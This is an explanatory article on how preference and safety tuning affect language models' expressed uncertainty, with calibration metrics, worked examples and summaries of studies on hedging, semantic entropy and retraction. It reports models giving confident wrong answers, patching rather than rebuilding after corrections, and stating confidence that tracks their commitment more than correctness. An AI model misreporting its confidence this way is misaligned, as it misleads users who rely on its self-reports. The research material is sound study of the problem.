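# How tuning changes expressed uncertainty, and whether language models can take back earlier commitments

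## What does it mean for a language model to commit to something and take it back?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini start out as such models, and their developers then tune them to give answers people like and to handle dangerous requests with care. Several research groups have found that this tuning also makes the models sound more confident than they should. In a long conversation, a confident wrong answer can do harm both on its own and through the later answers that build on it.

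Chatbots can sound sure when they are wrong. In a March 2025 test, the Columbia Journalism Review showed several chatbots snippets of news articles and asked for details such as the headline, date and publisher. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the version of ChatGPT tested answered wrongly 67% of the time, hedged in only 7.5% of its responses and never declined to answer. A hedge is a phrase like "it appears" that signals doubt. Hedges, stated percentages and "I don't know" are forms of expressed uncertainty, which is doubt that a reader can see in the words. Internal uncertainty is doubt that researchers can infer from the model's probabilities, its answers to a repeated question or its inner activity, whether or not the model expresses it in words.

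### Why a model can add but not erase

Language models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software running it picks one, appends it and feeds the longer text back in. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on how developers tune these models, writes the probability of a whole text as a product:

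$$P(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it, including those the model produced. The text the model works from at any point is called its context.

Software turns the whole chat into one long token sequence, with markers to show where each message starts and who wrote it. In one of Lambert's examples, a user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting, the assistant answers six, and the user asks whether it is sure. When the model computes its reply to that last message, the "six" is part of the input, just as the user's words are. An ordinary chat model can write more text after that answer but cannot remove it.

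*Micro Language Models Enable Instant Responses* (2026) describes a system that works under this constraint. A very small model writes the opening words of a reply, and a larger model in the cloud continues from there. If the opening is wrong, the larger model by default writes one sentence that begins with "Correction:" and then gives the full response. In an alternative mode, it uses a bridging sentence of at most twelve words to steer away from the mistake more gracefully. In both modes, the faulty words stay in place and the repair comes after them. The designers built these modes because earlier work had shown that models need outside guidance to recover from a wrong beginning.

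Reasoning models, which write out a long passage of working before they answer, can reject a draft by adding more text to that passage, so the user may receive an answer that shows no sign of the rejected draft. The software around a model, rather than the model itself, can also delete or rewrite parts of the transcript before the next call.

Picking a token also drops the record of how close the choice was. Suppose a model gives "spreadsheet" a probability of 0.6 and "log" 0.3, and the software picks "spreadsheet". The text now contains only the chosen word. The same model could recompute the probabilities from the same preceding text, but a reader can't see them.

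### The stages of training

Developers build a chat model in stages, and each stage rewards something different. The usual textbook order runs as follows.

A language model is first pretrained on a huge body of text, mostly from the web. Pretraining rewards the model for giving high probability to the token that comes next in the text. The resulting base model continues text and doesn't reliably answer questions. In Lambert's example, a base model given "What is the capital of France?" may continue with a list of similar questions about Germany and Italy.

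Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model to imitate the assistant's side of example conversations, token by token. Developers usually don't score the model on the user's words, so it learns to produce replies and not queries.

Preference tuning uses judgements of which of two answers is better to train a model to produce answers like the preferred ones. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a separate reward model to predict these judgements. The reward model gives each answer a score *r*, and the predicted chance that answer 1 beats answer 2 is σ(*r*₁ − *r*₂), where σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The chat model then learns to write answers with high scores, usually with a penalty for changing too much from its starting version. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from the same comparisons without a separate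 reward model.

Safety tuning rewards a model for handling harmful requests according to a written policy. OpenAI used to reward its models for choosing correctly between complying and refusing. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the method that replaced this in GPT-5. A grader gives each answer a helpfulness score *h* and a safety score *s*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is *h* × *s*. A clearly unsafe answer therefore gets no reward, however helpful it is, and a safe but useless answer gets little. A refusal can still score well if it gives a reason and offers a workable alternative.

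Reinforcement learning on checkable answers applies to mathematics, code and other tasks where a program can test the result. In its simplest form, the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else.

Real training recipes are messier than this. The safety training that Yuan and colleagues describe is part of the supervised and reinforcement stages rather than a separate last step. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from 2025, went through large-scale reinforcement learning on checkable problems before a second round of supervised fine-tuning, and preference rewards came in only at the end. Lambert describes 2026 recipes in which developers train several specialist models and then merge their skills into one. This makes it hard to tell what a given stage does to a model's confidence, because a finished chat model differs from its base model in many ways at once.

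Two features of these rewards can affect how models express doubt and correct earlier answers. First, a simple 1-or-0 reward gives "I don't know" the same score as a wrong guess, so the model never loses reward by guessing. Lambert notes that preference judgements can also favour a confident or supportive answer over an accurate or suitably uncertain one. Second, standard RLHF treats one prompt and one reply as a complete episode, and the reply doesn't shape the next prompt. The score therefore doesn't reflect how hard the answer will be to take back three messages later. Developers can train over longer conversations, but that isn't the standard setup.

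### What counts as a commitment

Linguists use "commitment" in a similar sense. Ulmer and colleagues review work on how speakers adjust their commitment to a claim. A speaker who says "I am sure that the deadline is tomorrow" endorses the claim strongly and risks more blame if it is false than one who says "The deadline might be tomorrow." Studies of human speakers find that confident ones persuade at first but lose credibility when they turn out to be wrong, while trust in hedged statements holds up better.

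Here, a commitment is anything that later text in the conversation relies on, whether or not anyone has stated it. The strength of a model's wording therefore shows only part of what it has committed to. If an assistant writes "this is probably a spreadsheet" and then writes forty lines of spreadsheet code, it has committed to that guess despite the hedge, because the code depends on it.

The clearest case of a commitment is a stated answer. In an example from Yang and Jia (2025), *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, a user asks for a politician born in New York City and the model answers "Hillary Clinton". The claim appears in the model's output, and anyone can check that it is false.

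An unstated assumption about what the user wants is harder to spot. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Clarification Is Not Correction*, a study from Meta, open with a user who wants help polishing a memo for "tomorrow's review". Without saying so, the assistant assumes the review is a board meeting and writes in a smooth executive style. The user then explains that the memo is for an engineering postmortem, a meeting to work out why a software release failed. The assistant adds root causes and mitigation steps, but the memo still plays down the failure as a learning moment. Lin and colleagues use the term "contamination" for traces of a corrected assumption that remain in the final output.

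An assistant might promise to do something later, such as ask before deleting any file or recheck the totals at the end. An ordinary chat model stores that promise only in the text of the conversation, unless someone has given it a memory or a task list. The promise works only if those words, which may be many pages back by then, still influence the tokens the model generates later.

### Revising, withdrawing and retracting

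Revising means replacing an earlier answer or assumption with another. Withdrawing means no longer relying on it, with or without a replacement. Retracting means saying openly that one's earlier statement was wrong.

Retraction and revision can easily occur separately. After answering "Hillary Clinton", a model could add that she was born in Chicago and stop there, which would retract the answer without replacing it. Or it could offer Theodore Roosevelt, who does fit, without mentioning Clinton again. That would be a revision without a retraction, and a user who skims may think both names are correct. Withdrawing a promise mostly consists of telling the user that it no longer holds. If an assistant promises to ask before deleting a file and then deletes it without asking, it has broken the promise without withdrawing it, and the user may keep relying on that promise.

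Yang and Jia use a stricter definition of retraction than this one. They count only cases in which the model acknowledges its error immediately and without a prompt, whether or not a correct answer follows. Self-correction differs in that it aims for a correct final answer, and researchers have mostly asked the model to check its own work. Yang and Jia also exclude reasoning models, on the grounds that these retract frequently (with phrases like "Wait, no") and explore unnecessary alternatives. We therefore can't assume that a low retraction rate in an ordinary chat model would hold for a reasoning model.

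A model can also acknowledge a correction without acting on it, or act on it without acknowledging it. Lin and colleagues measured the two separately. In coding tasks, the models acknowledged the user's correction 93.5% of the time and revised their behaviour 86.4% of the time. In writing tasks, they acknowledged it 84.0% of the time and revised their behaviour 94.3% of the time. The gaps are modest, and the study covers two Gemini models, one of which also served as the judge. Still, whether a model acknowledges a correction is poor evidence of whether it has changed its work.

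### An invented example: cleaning the file

Suppose a user asks an assistant for a script to "clean the file". The assistant assumes the file is a spreadsheet and writes a Python script that loads a table, removes duplicate rows and rows with empty cells, and saves the result. In a second message, the user asks for a backup copy first, and the assistant adds that step. In a third message, the user mentions that the file is a web server log.

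A patched reply thanks the user for clarifying and changes the line that reads the file:

```python
import shutil
import pandas as pd

shutil.copy("server.log", "server.log.bak")
table = pd.read_csv("server.log", sep=" ", header=None,
                    on_bad_lines="skip")
table = table.drop_duplicates().dropna()
table.to_csv("server_clean.csv", index=False)
```

The program now opens a log, but it still processes it as a spreadsheet and saves the result as a table. It deletes duplicate lines, even though two identical lines in a log can record two real events, such as two failed logins in the same second. It also discards lines that have more or fewer fields than the first, which could easily include the error messages the user cares about.

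A rebuilt reply goes back to the request and asks what "clean" could mean for a log. It might say that the earlier script assumed a spreadsheet and that its steps for duplicates and empty cells don't suit a log. Then it could offer something cautious:

```python
import shutil

shutil.copy("server.log", "server.log.bak")
with open("server.log.bak") as source, open("server.log", "w") as target:
    for line in source:
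        if " DEBUG " not in line:
            target.write(line)
```

Along with the code, the model would ask whether the user also wants to remove old entries or mask personal data. It would keep the backup, because the user asked for one and the backup never depended on the spreadsheet. Patching is sometimes the right response, such as when the user only corrects the file's name and one line needs to change.

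Lin and colleagues put the difference in terms of probability. Let *z* stand for a possible reading of the request, *D* for the dialogue so far and *c* for the user's clarification. An ideal assistant would update by Bayes' rule:

$$p(z\mid D,c)\;\propto\;p(c\mid z,D)\;p(z\mid D)$$

Suppose the assistant starts by assigning a probability of 0.6 to a spreadsheet, 0.3 to a log and 0.1 to something else. A user with a spreadsheet would hardly ever call it a server log, so *p*(*c* | *z*, *D*) is close to zero for that reading. The assistant should then rule out the spreadsheet and base its reply on the remaining readings. In the failure that Lin and colleagues describe, the assistant behaves as if the spreadsheet had a probability of 1 from the start, and the clarification doesn't bring it down to zero. Researchers can only infer this probability from the output.

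When the model writes the rebuilt reply, its context still contains the spreadsheet version of the script, a few hundred tokens earlier. "Rebuilt" therefore describes the resulting program rather than how the model produced it.

### The two-part question

The assistant in the example may have made two separate mistakes. It may have had good reason to doubt that the file was a spreadsheet but expressed no doubt. When the user corrected it, it may also have patched its earlier work when it should have rebuilt it. If the first reply had begun with "assuming this is a spreadsheet", the user would probably have objected immediately, and there would have been less to undo. But the assistant could still have handled that objection badly. Even a well-calibrated model, whose confidence matches its accuracy, could be bad at abandoning an assumption after writing code that depends on it.

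The first question is whether tuning removes a model's internal uncertainty or only keeps it out of the model's output. The second is whether a model whose uncertainty is hidden can still take back an earlier commitment when the conversation gives it reason to.

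## How is a model's uncertainty measured?

Researchers have to measure a model's internal uncertainty separately from the uncertainty it expresses to find out whether tuning removes the internal uncertainty or only hides it. For internal uncertainty, they mostly look at token probabilities and at how much the answers vary when they repeat a question. For expressed uncertainty, they ask the model for a percentage or look for hedging words. These measurements often disagree, so a claim that a model is "overconfident" is hard to interpret without knowing which measurement it is based on.

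### Token probabilities

Uncertainty is simplest to measure on multiple-choice questions. If the model answers "B", its confidence is the probability it gave to the token "B". For a longer answer, researchers multiply the probabilities of all the tokens, but this gives longer answers lower scores. For example, twenty tokens at 0.9 each have a product of about 0.12. Researchers often correct for this by taking the *T*-th root of the product, where *T* is the number of tokens, which gives 0.9 in this example.

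*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that token probabilities are the only confidence signal built into a language model. Researchers have to ask the model for other signals or interpret them. But some companies don't give researchers access to token probabilities.

*Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) explains that token probabilities also mix uncertainty about the facts with uncertainty about the phrasing. When asked for the capital of France, a model can give nearly all its probability to answers that mean Paris and still split that probability between "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris".

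### Variation between samples

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, avoid the phrasing problem by comparing meanings. They ask the model the same question ten times, picking tokens with some randomness. A second model then checks the answers in pairs, and two answers go into the same cluster if each implies the other. Semantic entropy measures how widely the answers spread over these clusters.

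*HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark for methods that detect false statements, uses a simple version that needs only the answers themselves. With *K* answers in *M* clusters, the probability of a meaning is its cluster's share of the answers:

$$H=-\sum_{k=1}^{M}p_k\log p_k,\qquad p_k=\frac{|C_k|}{K}$$

One question in Farquhar and colleagues' paper asks for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. The model sometimes gives the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D. If six out of ten answers were G12C and four were G12D, the semantic entropy would be 0.67 (using natural logarithms). It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed.

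A model can give contradictory answers to the same question and sound sure each time. Farquhar and colleagues asked Meta's Llama 2 Chat what the protein STARD10 does. The protein transfers lipids, but one reply said it regulates a cell-growth pathway called mTOR, another said it helps organise the cell's internal skeleton, and a third gave it a role in the recombination of chromosomes. None of these replies contained a hedge, so a user who saw only one would have had no sign that the model might have said something quite different.

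Semantic entropy can be a misleading measure of uncertainty. A model that learned a common misconception may repeat it ten times out of ten, which gives an entropy of zero. The clustering can also be too strict. When the model answered a question about a launch date with "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in others, the method counted these as different meanings and wrongly signaled uncertainty. Answers can also vary because the question is ambiguous rather than because the model lacks knowledge. Ten scripts for "clean the file" might differ because nobody specified the kind of file.

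The method also requires many answers to each question. *Semantic Entropy Probes* describes a substitute that takes less computation because it avoids this repeated sampling. A probe, here a small classifier, learns to predict semantic entropy from the model's activations, the numbers passing through its network as it processes text.

### Stated percentages and hedges

Researchers can ask any chat model how likely its answer is to be right, even if they have no access to its probabilities. The model may reply with a number from 0 to 100 or a label such as "highly likely". Models tend to give answers near the top of the scale. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) describes an extreme case. On a set of hard exam questions, Google's Gemma 4 gave a confidence of exactly 100 in 292 of 296 usable replies, but it had answered only 60% of those questions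 correctly.

Hedging words are harder to score because people don't agree on what they mean. Ulmer and colleagues cite studies in which people used or understood "possible" to mean probabilities from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. They also examined five commercial models and found that strengthening and weakening words sometimes matched correctness perfectly, but sometimes the worse answers had the firmer wording.

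### Three ways to score confidence

Scoring a model's uncertainty requires a confidence *p̂ᵢ* between 0 and 1 for each answer *i*, and a mark *yᵢ* that is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model is well calibrated if its answers at 70% confidence are right 70% of the time, and likewise at every other level.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a model falls short of this. Researchers sort *N* answers into bins by confidence, such as 80–90% and 90–100%. In each bin *Bₘ*, they take the gap between the share of right answers and the average confidence, and then average the gaps, weighted by bin size:

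$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The expected calibration error (ECE) depends on the choice of bins. Suppose a model gives 50 answers at 82% confidence, all of them right, and 50 at 88%, of which 35 are right. With one bin for 80–90%, average confidence and accuracy are both 85%, so the ECE is 0. With bins half as wide, the ECE is 0.18.

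The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, so lower is better:

$$\mathrm{BS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat p_i-y_i)^2$$

It is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster who wants the lowest expected loss should report honest probabilities. Suppose an answer has a probability *p* of being right and the model reports *q*. The expected loss is

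$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2=(q-p)^2+p(1-p)$$

The second term doesn't depend on the report, and the first is zero only when *q* = *p*, so an honest report has the lowest average penalty. With *p* = 0.7, that penalty is 0.21, compared with 0.25 for a report of 0.9. Some reasonable-looking scores lack this property. If the penalty were the plain distance between *q* and the outcome, exaggerating would reduce the average penalty from 0.42 for a report of 0.7 to 0.30 for a report of 1.

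AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means confidence does no better than chance. Only the order of the confidences matters, so halving all of them leaves the AUROC unchanged. Researchers also use AUROC for other yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a model later withholds an answer.

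### Perfect calibration without discrimination

Two hypothetical models each answer 100 questions and get 66 right. Model 1 gives 60 answers at 90% confidence and gets 42 of them right. It gives the other 40 at 60% confidence and gets 24 right. Model 2 gives every answer at 66% confidence.

Model 1 is right only 70% of the time when it claims 90%, and its 60% answers are exactly as reliable as it claims. Its ECE is therefore 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12. For its Brier score, the squared errors add up as follows:

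$$\frac{42(0.1)^2+18(0.9)^2+24(0.4)^2+16(0.6)^2}{100}=0.246$$

AUROC compares each right answer with each wrong one, which makes 66 × 34 = 2,244 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 672 pairs, and the two tie in 1,140. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is (672 + 570) / 2,244, or about 0.55.

| | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.12 | 0.246 | 0.55 |
| Model 2 | 0 | 0.224 | 0.50 |

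Model 2 is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. It also has the better Brier score, because the score heavily penalizes Model 1's 18 wrong answers at 90%. But replacing every "90%" with "70%" would easily fix Model 1. Its ECE would fall to 0 and its Brier score to 0.222, slightly better than Model 2's, while its AUROC stayed the same. Relabelling can't help Model 2 in this way, because its confidence is the same for every answer and so gives no information about which ones to check.

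For this reason, an ECE is hard to interpret on its own, and public reports on models often don't include one. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for recent models from nine families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them. They describe this as an illustration rather than a complete survey.

### How far the measurements disagree

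Farquhar and colleagues found that semantic entropy detected wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of models and tasks. Entropy computed from the token sequences, without grouping them by meaning, reached 0.69.

Hedging words can give a very different picture of a model's uncertainty from other measures. In *Uncertainty-Based Abstention in LLMs Improves Safety and Reduces Hallucinations*, Tomani, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) counted the hedging words in answers from Llama 2 models. On trivia questions, semantic entropy separated the tuned model's right and wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.85, while the hedge count scored 0.51, close to chance. The hedge count was better at spotting questions with no answer, such as "What color iPhone did Einstein prefer?", scoring 0.75 to semantic entropy's 0.60.

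One plausible explanation is that the model had learned to hedge on odd-looking questions, whether or not it knew the answer. Llama 2 is an old model, and its scores may not apply to newer ones. Still, much of its internal uncertainty did not show in the wording of its trivia answers. Semantic entropy isn't always reliable either. On school mathematics problems, its AUROC was 0.43, slightly worse than guessing.

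### What stated confidence predicts

Kumaran, a researcher at Google DeepMind, tested whether a model's stated confidence behaves like an estimate of the chance that its answer is right. First, the model answered a question. In a separate call, it saw the question and its answer and rated how likely the answer was to be correct, on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". In a third call, it chose whether to commit to the answer, which a fictitious user would then see, or to abstain and say "I don't know". The earlier prompts didn't mention this choice.

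For comparison, Kumaran rescaled the token probability of the chosen option, using a separate set of questions, so that it was roughly calibrated. The table gives AUROC values for four models without a reasoning step on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions that Kumaran made multiple-choice.

| Model | Stated confidence: correctness | Stated confidence: commit or abstain | Token probability: correctness | Token probability: commit or abstain |
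|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Qwen 3 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.67 |

In every row of the table, stated confidence predicted the model's decision better than it predicted the truth. The gap averaged 0.16 over 46 combinations of model, test, prompt and rating format. For token probabilities, the average gap was statistically indistinguishable from zero, although Gemma 3 and GPT-4o show a gap in this table. The standard prompt urged the models to be careful. A neutral version reduced GPT-4o's abstentions from 72% to 35% of the SimpleQA questions, but the gap for stated confidence remained.

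The gap alone doesn't prove much, because it could appear even if stated confidence were purely an estimate of correctness. If the model committed whenever that estimate exceeded 70%, stated confidence would predict the decision perfectly but correctness only imperfectly, since some answers rated at 90% would be wrong. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probability could account for. If the ratings were only a noisy estimate of correctness, the remainder should have been noise. The remainder still predicted the decision, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49).

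This test assumes that token probability captures most of the model's evidence about its answer. That is reasonable for models that answer at once, but less so for reasoning models, whose uncertainty may be spread over a long passage of working. The four reasoning models in the study showed a similar gap between decision and truth, but their stated confidence predicted correctness better than token probability did in four of the seven cases where Kumaran could compare the two.

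Kumaran also trained probes on Gemma 4's activations just after the answer, before the model had seen the commit-or-abstain question. A probe that predicted the model's later decision reached an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.66 for a probe that predicted correctness. At the end of the question, before the answer options, the decision probe's AUROC was only 0.68, so most of the signal appeared once the answer was in the text.

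*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran and four colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion. In all four models tested, stated confidence was worse than calibrated token probability at separating right from wrong answers, but it independently helped predict abstention.

A self-report of "90%" from such a model is therefore better evidence that the model will keep its answer than that the answer is right. It does say a little about correctness, since the AUROC values are mostly slightly above 0.5. But someone who uses it to decide which answers to check will tend to skip the wrong answers that the model is most likely to keep. The experiment gave the models no new evidence before the final choice, so it measured whether they would withhold an answer rather than whether they would change one.

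### One answer at one moment

A model that is well calibrated on one test may be poorly calibrated on another. In Kumaran's data, the stated confidence of Gemini 3 Flash had an ECE of 0.02 on SimpleQA, where the model got 91% of the questions right, and 0.48 on Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test where it got 32% right. Its AUROC was nearly the same on both (0.64 and 0.62), so its ECE was low on SimpleQA largely because the questions were easy enough for its high confidence to match its accuracy.

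The scores also require a definite answer to mark. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that grading only the final answer misses confident errors in a reasoning model's working. Unstated assumptions are even harder to score. If an assistant treats a log as a spreadsheet without saying so, it has given no confidence in that guess, and nobody has marked the guess right or wrong.

Even with clear answers, these scores don't measure whether confidence changes when evidence arrives. A model that answers 100 questions at 70% confidence and gets 70 right has an ECE of 0. If it then receives documents that settle every question, but ignores them and repeats the same answers at 70%, its ECE is still 0. A second model that uses the documents to correct its 30 errors and raises its confidence to 100% also has an ECE of 0. Their Brier scores differ, at 0.21 for the first model and 0 for the second,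 but a score of 0.21 doesn't show whether a model ignored the evidence or never received any. To find that out, researchers have to score the same questions before and after the evidence arrives.

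## What do preference tuning and safety tuning do to expressed uncertainty?

Pretraining and preference tuning score a model differently. Pretraining penalizes a model for giving a low probability to text that people wrote, which favours spreading probability over the possible answers when the model is unsure what comes next. Preference tuning rewards the model for the answers it produces, which favours putting all the probability on the most likely answer. Tuning can therefore reduce a model's internal uncertainty as well as change its wording, and researchers have found evidence of both.

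### Why a reward can remove doubt

Suppose a model faces many questions where answer A is right 70% of the time and answer B is right 30% of the time, and nothing in the question shows which. The model gives A a probability of *q*. Pretraining uses log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the text that actually followed. The average loss is

$$L(q)=-0.7\ln q-0.3\ln(1-q)$$

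The slope of the loss, −0.7/*q* + 0.3/(1 − *q*), is zero at *q* = 0.7, so the loss is lowest when the model's probability matches the true frequency. The loss is 0.61 at that point and rises to 1.39 at *q* = 0.99, because the model then gives the right answer a probability of only 1% on 30% of the questions.

Now suppose the model picks an answer at random according to its probabilities and receives a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The average reward is

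$$R(q)=0.7q+0.3(1-q)=0.3+0.4q$$

The expected reward is 0.58 at *q* = 0.7 and rises in a straight line to 0.70 at *q* = 1. Every time the model answers B, it gives up some expected reward, so the best policy is always to answer A. The model will then give A a token probability of 100% but still be wrong on 30% of the questions.

The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model softens this. If β is the weight of the penalty, π₀(*y*) is the starting probability of answer *y* and *r*(*y*) is its expected reward, the best policy is

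$$\pi(y)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y)\,e^{\,r(y)/\beta}$$

In the example, the starting probabilities and the expected rewards are both 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. The odds of A against B become (0.7/0.3) × *e*^(0.4/β). The model then answers A about 86% of the time with β = 0.4 and about 99% of the time with β = 0.1. The table shows the same calculation for other starting points, assuming the starting model is well calibrated.

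| Probability of A before tuning | After tuning, β = 0.4 | After tuning, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 71% | 92% |
| 70% | 86% | 99.2% |
| 90% | 98.5% | over 99.99% |

The rows keep the same order in every column because the log odds after tuning are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) + (2*p* − 1)/β, where *p* is the starting probability of A, and both terms grow with *p*. In this idealised case, tuning damages the model's calibration but leaves its AUROC unchanged, so mapping the probabilities to new values could restore the calibration.

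However, the remaining differences can become too small to notice. If a model answers A with 70% probability, ten sampled answers will all be A only 3% of the time. At 99.2%, they will all be A 92% of the time, and the semantic entropy computed from them will then be zero.

A 1-or-0 reward also gives no credit for "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues (2025), cited by Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, point out that most benchmarks score it the same way. Under this scoring, a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, while abstaining earns none. Developers who choose between versions of a model by benchmark score will therefore tend to choose the one that guesses.

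Kalai and colleagues suggest penalizing confident errors more than admissions of ignorance. Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer loses *c* points, and an admission of ignorance scores 0. A guess with probability *p* of being right then scores *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) on average, which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). The model should therefore guess only if it is more than 50% sure when the penalty is 1 point, and more than 75% sure when the penalty is 3 points.

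### Calibration before and after tuning

The log-loss argument is simple for a one-token answer but harder to apply to full sentences, which can express the same answer in many ways. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, a study from Apple, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) explain why base models can be well calibrated even about the meaning of whole answers. They have the model answer each question 50 times and group the answers by meaning, as with semantic entropy. The model's confidence is the share of answers in the largest group, and the model counts as right if that group matches the correct answer.

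Suppose a base model is 70% confident on a set of questions but right on only 60% of them. It could reduce its log loss by lowering the probability of every wording of its top answer. With only two possible answers, moving from 70% to 60% cuts the loss from 0.696 to 0.673. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment would reduce its loss. They assume, with only partial proofs, that pretraining finds any such improvement that is easy to learn.

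The adjustment has to change the probability of the first token, so it is easy to learn only if the model can predict at the start how likely it is to reach each answer. That seems plausible for "What is the capital of France?" and much less so for a long calculation. To test this, Nakkiran and colleagues trained small add-ons for a family of base models to predict the spread of a model's own answers from the question alone. Calibration was better where the add-on predicted this spread well.

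More than 650 tests covered models from the Qwen, Mistral and Llama families, among others, using trivia and mathematics questions. Base models that answered in a word or a sentence were almost always well calibrated, including very small ones. Many tuned models were not well calibrated, and these were usually overconfident.

The most informative comparison is between three versions of Mistral-7B, a 2023 model: the base model, one with supervised fine-tuning, and one with supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. This fits the theory, since supervised fine-tuning uses log loss, as pretraining does, and DPO doesn't. It also suggests that the miscalibration comes from preference tuning rather than from chat training in general. However, the comparison covers only one family of small models, and the DPO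 stage introduced new data as well as a new objective.

Writing out their reasoning before answering also worsened models' calibration, even in base models. On mathematics problems, the base models' most common final answer was almost always right, but it often made up only a modest share of the 50 samples, so they were underconfident. Tuned models that wrote out their reasoning were underconfident on school mathematics and overconfident on a harder set. The 70/30 argument doesn't predict underconfidence, so it can't fully explain the calibration of models that reason before they answer.

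Tomani and colleagues found signs in Llama 2 that tuning reduces internal uncertainty without eliminating it. The tuned version was more confident than the base version, and its answers had fewer distinct meanings. But across five sets of questions, semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers about equally well in both, with an average AUROC of 0.68 before tuning and 0.69 after. Discarding the quarter of trivia answers with the highest semantic entropy raised the tuned model's accuracy from 84.4% to 92.6%.

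### Why hedges disappear

Users see a model's words rather than its probabilities, and preference tuning can change those words directly. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) compared hedges with words of certainty, such as "I'm 100% certain", at different stages of training. They tested three early GPT-3 models (base, supervised and RLHF) and Llama 2 with and without tuning. The base and supervised models used more hedges than words of certainty, whereas words of certainty were more common in the models with RLHF.

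To find out why, they had a public reward model from the OpenAssistant project score openings such as "I think it's" and "The answer is" in reply to questions about capital cities. Plain statements received an average score of 4.03, openings with words of certainty 0.82, and hedged openings −1.86. Under the usual formula for reward models, σ(*r*₁ − *r*₂), the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged openings corresponds to a predicted 99.7% chance that a person would prefer the plain one.

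People's actual preferences were much weaker. Zhou and colleagues counted both kinds of wording in the human comparisons that had gone into the reward model:

| | In preferred answers | In rejected answers |
|---|---|---|
| Hedges | 4.47% | 5.02% |
| Words of certainty | 2.72% | 2.95% |

Raters disliked hedges, but they didn't prefer words of certainty, which were also slightly more common in the answers they rejected. When raters compared hedged texts directly with plain ones, they chose the hedged texts 9% less often.

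Raters may have rejected hedged answers in these counts because such answers are worse on average, rather than because they express doubt. When Zhou and colleagues asked nine chat models to mark their certainty on multiple-choice questions, answers with words of certainty were right 53% of the time and hedged answers 32% of the time. A rater who always picked the more accurate answer, regardless of tone, would therefore have rejected more hedged answers. The test of the reward model avoids this problem because the openings contained no answers that could be right or wrong. But such fragments are unusual inputs, so the large gap in scores may exaggerate the gap for full replies.

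Readers also treat the absence of a hedge as a sign of confidence, so a model can seem sure just by leaving out "I think". Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people the openings of answers to hard geography questions and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. About 90% relied on the answer when the opening expressed certainty, and about the same share did when it was a plain statement. When the opening was hedged, about 90% chose to look it up.

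Overconfidence also had a lasting effect. In another experiment, participants answered 50 questions with the help of an imaginary assistant and learned after each one whether they had been right to rely on it. For one group, the assistant was overconfident five times in the first 20 questions and perfectly calibrated afterwards. These participants made the right choice 76% of the time in the early rounds and 86% in the later ones. A group whose assistant was underconfident five times started lower, at 66%, but rose to 98%.

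### Hedges before tuning

A base model can hedge often without hedging more on the answers it gets wrong. In Tomani and colleagues' tests of Llama 2, the number of hedges in an answer predicted whether it was right barely better than chance, with an average AUROC of 0.54 in the base version and 0.53 in the tuned version (chance is 0.5). By this measure, the base model's hedging was hardly informative to begin with, so tuning had little useful information about uncertainty to remove.

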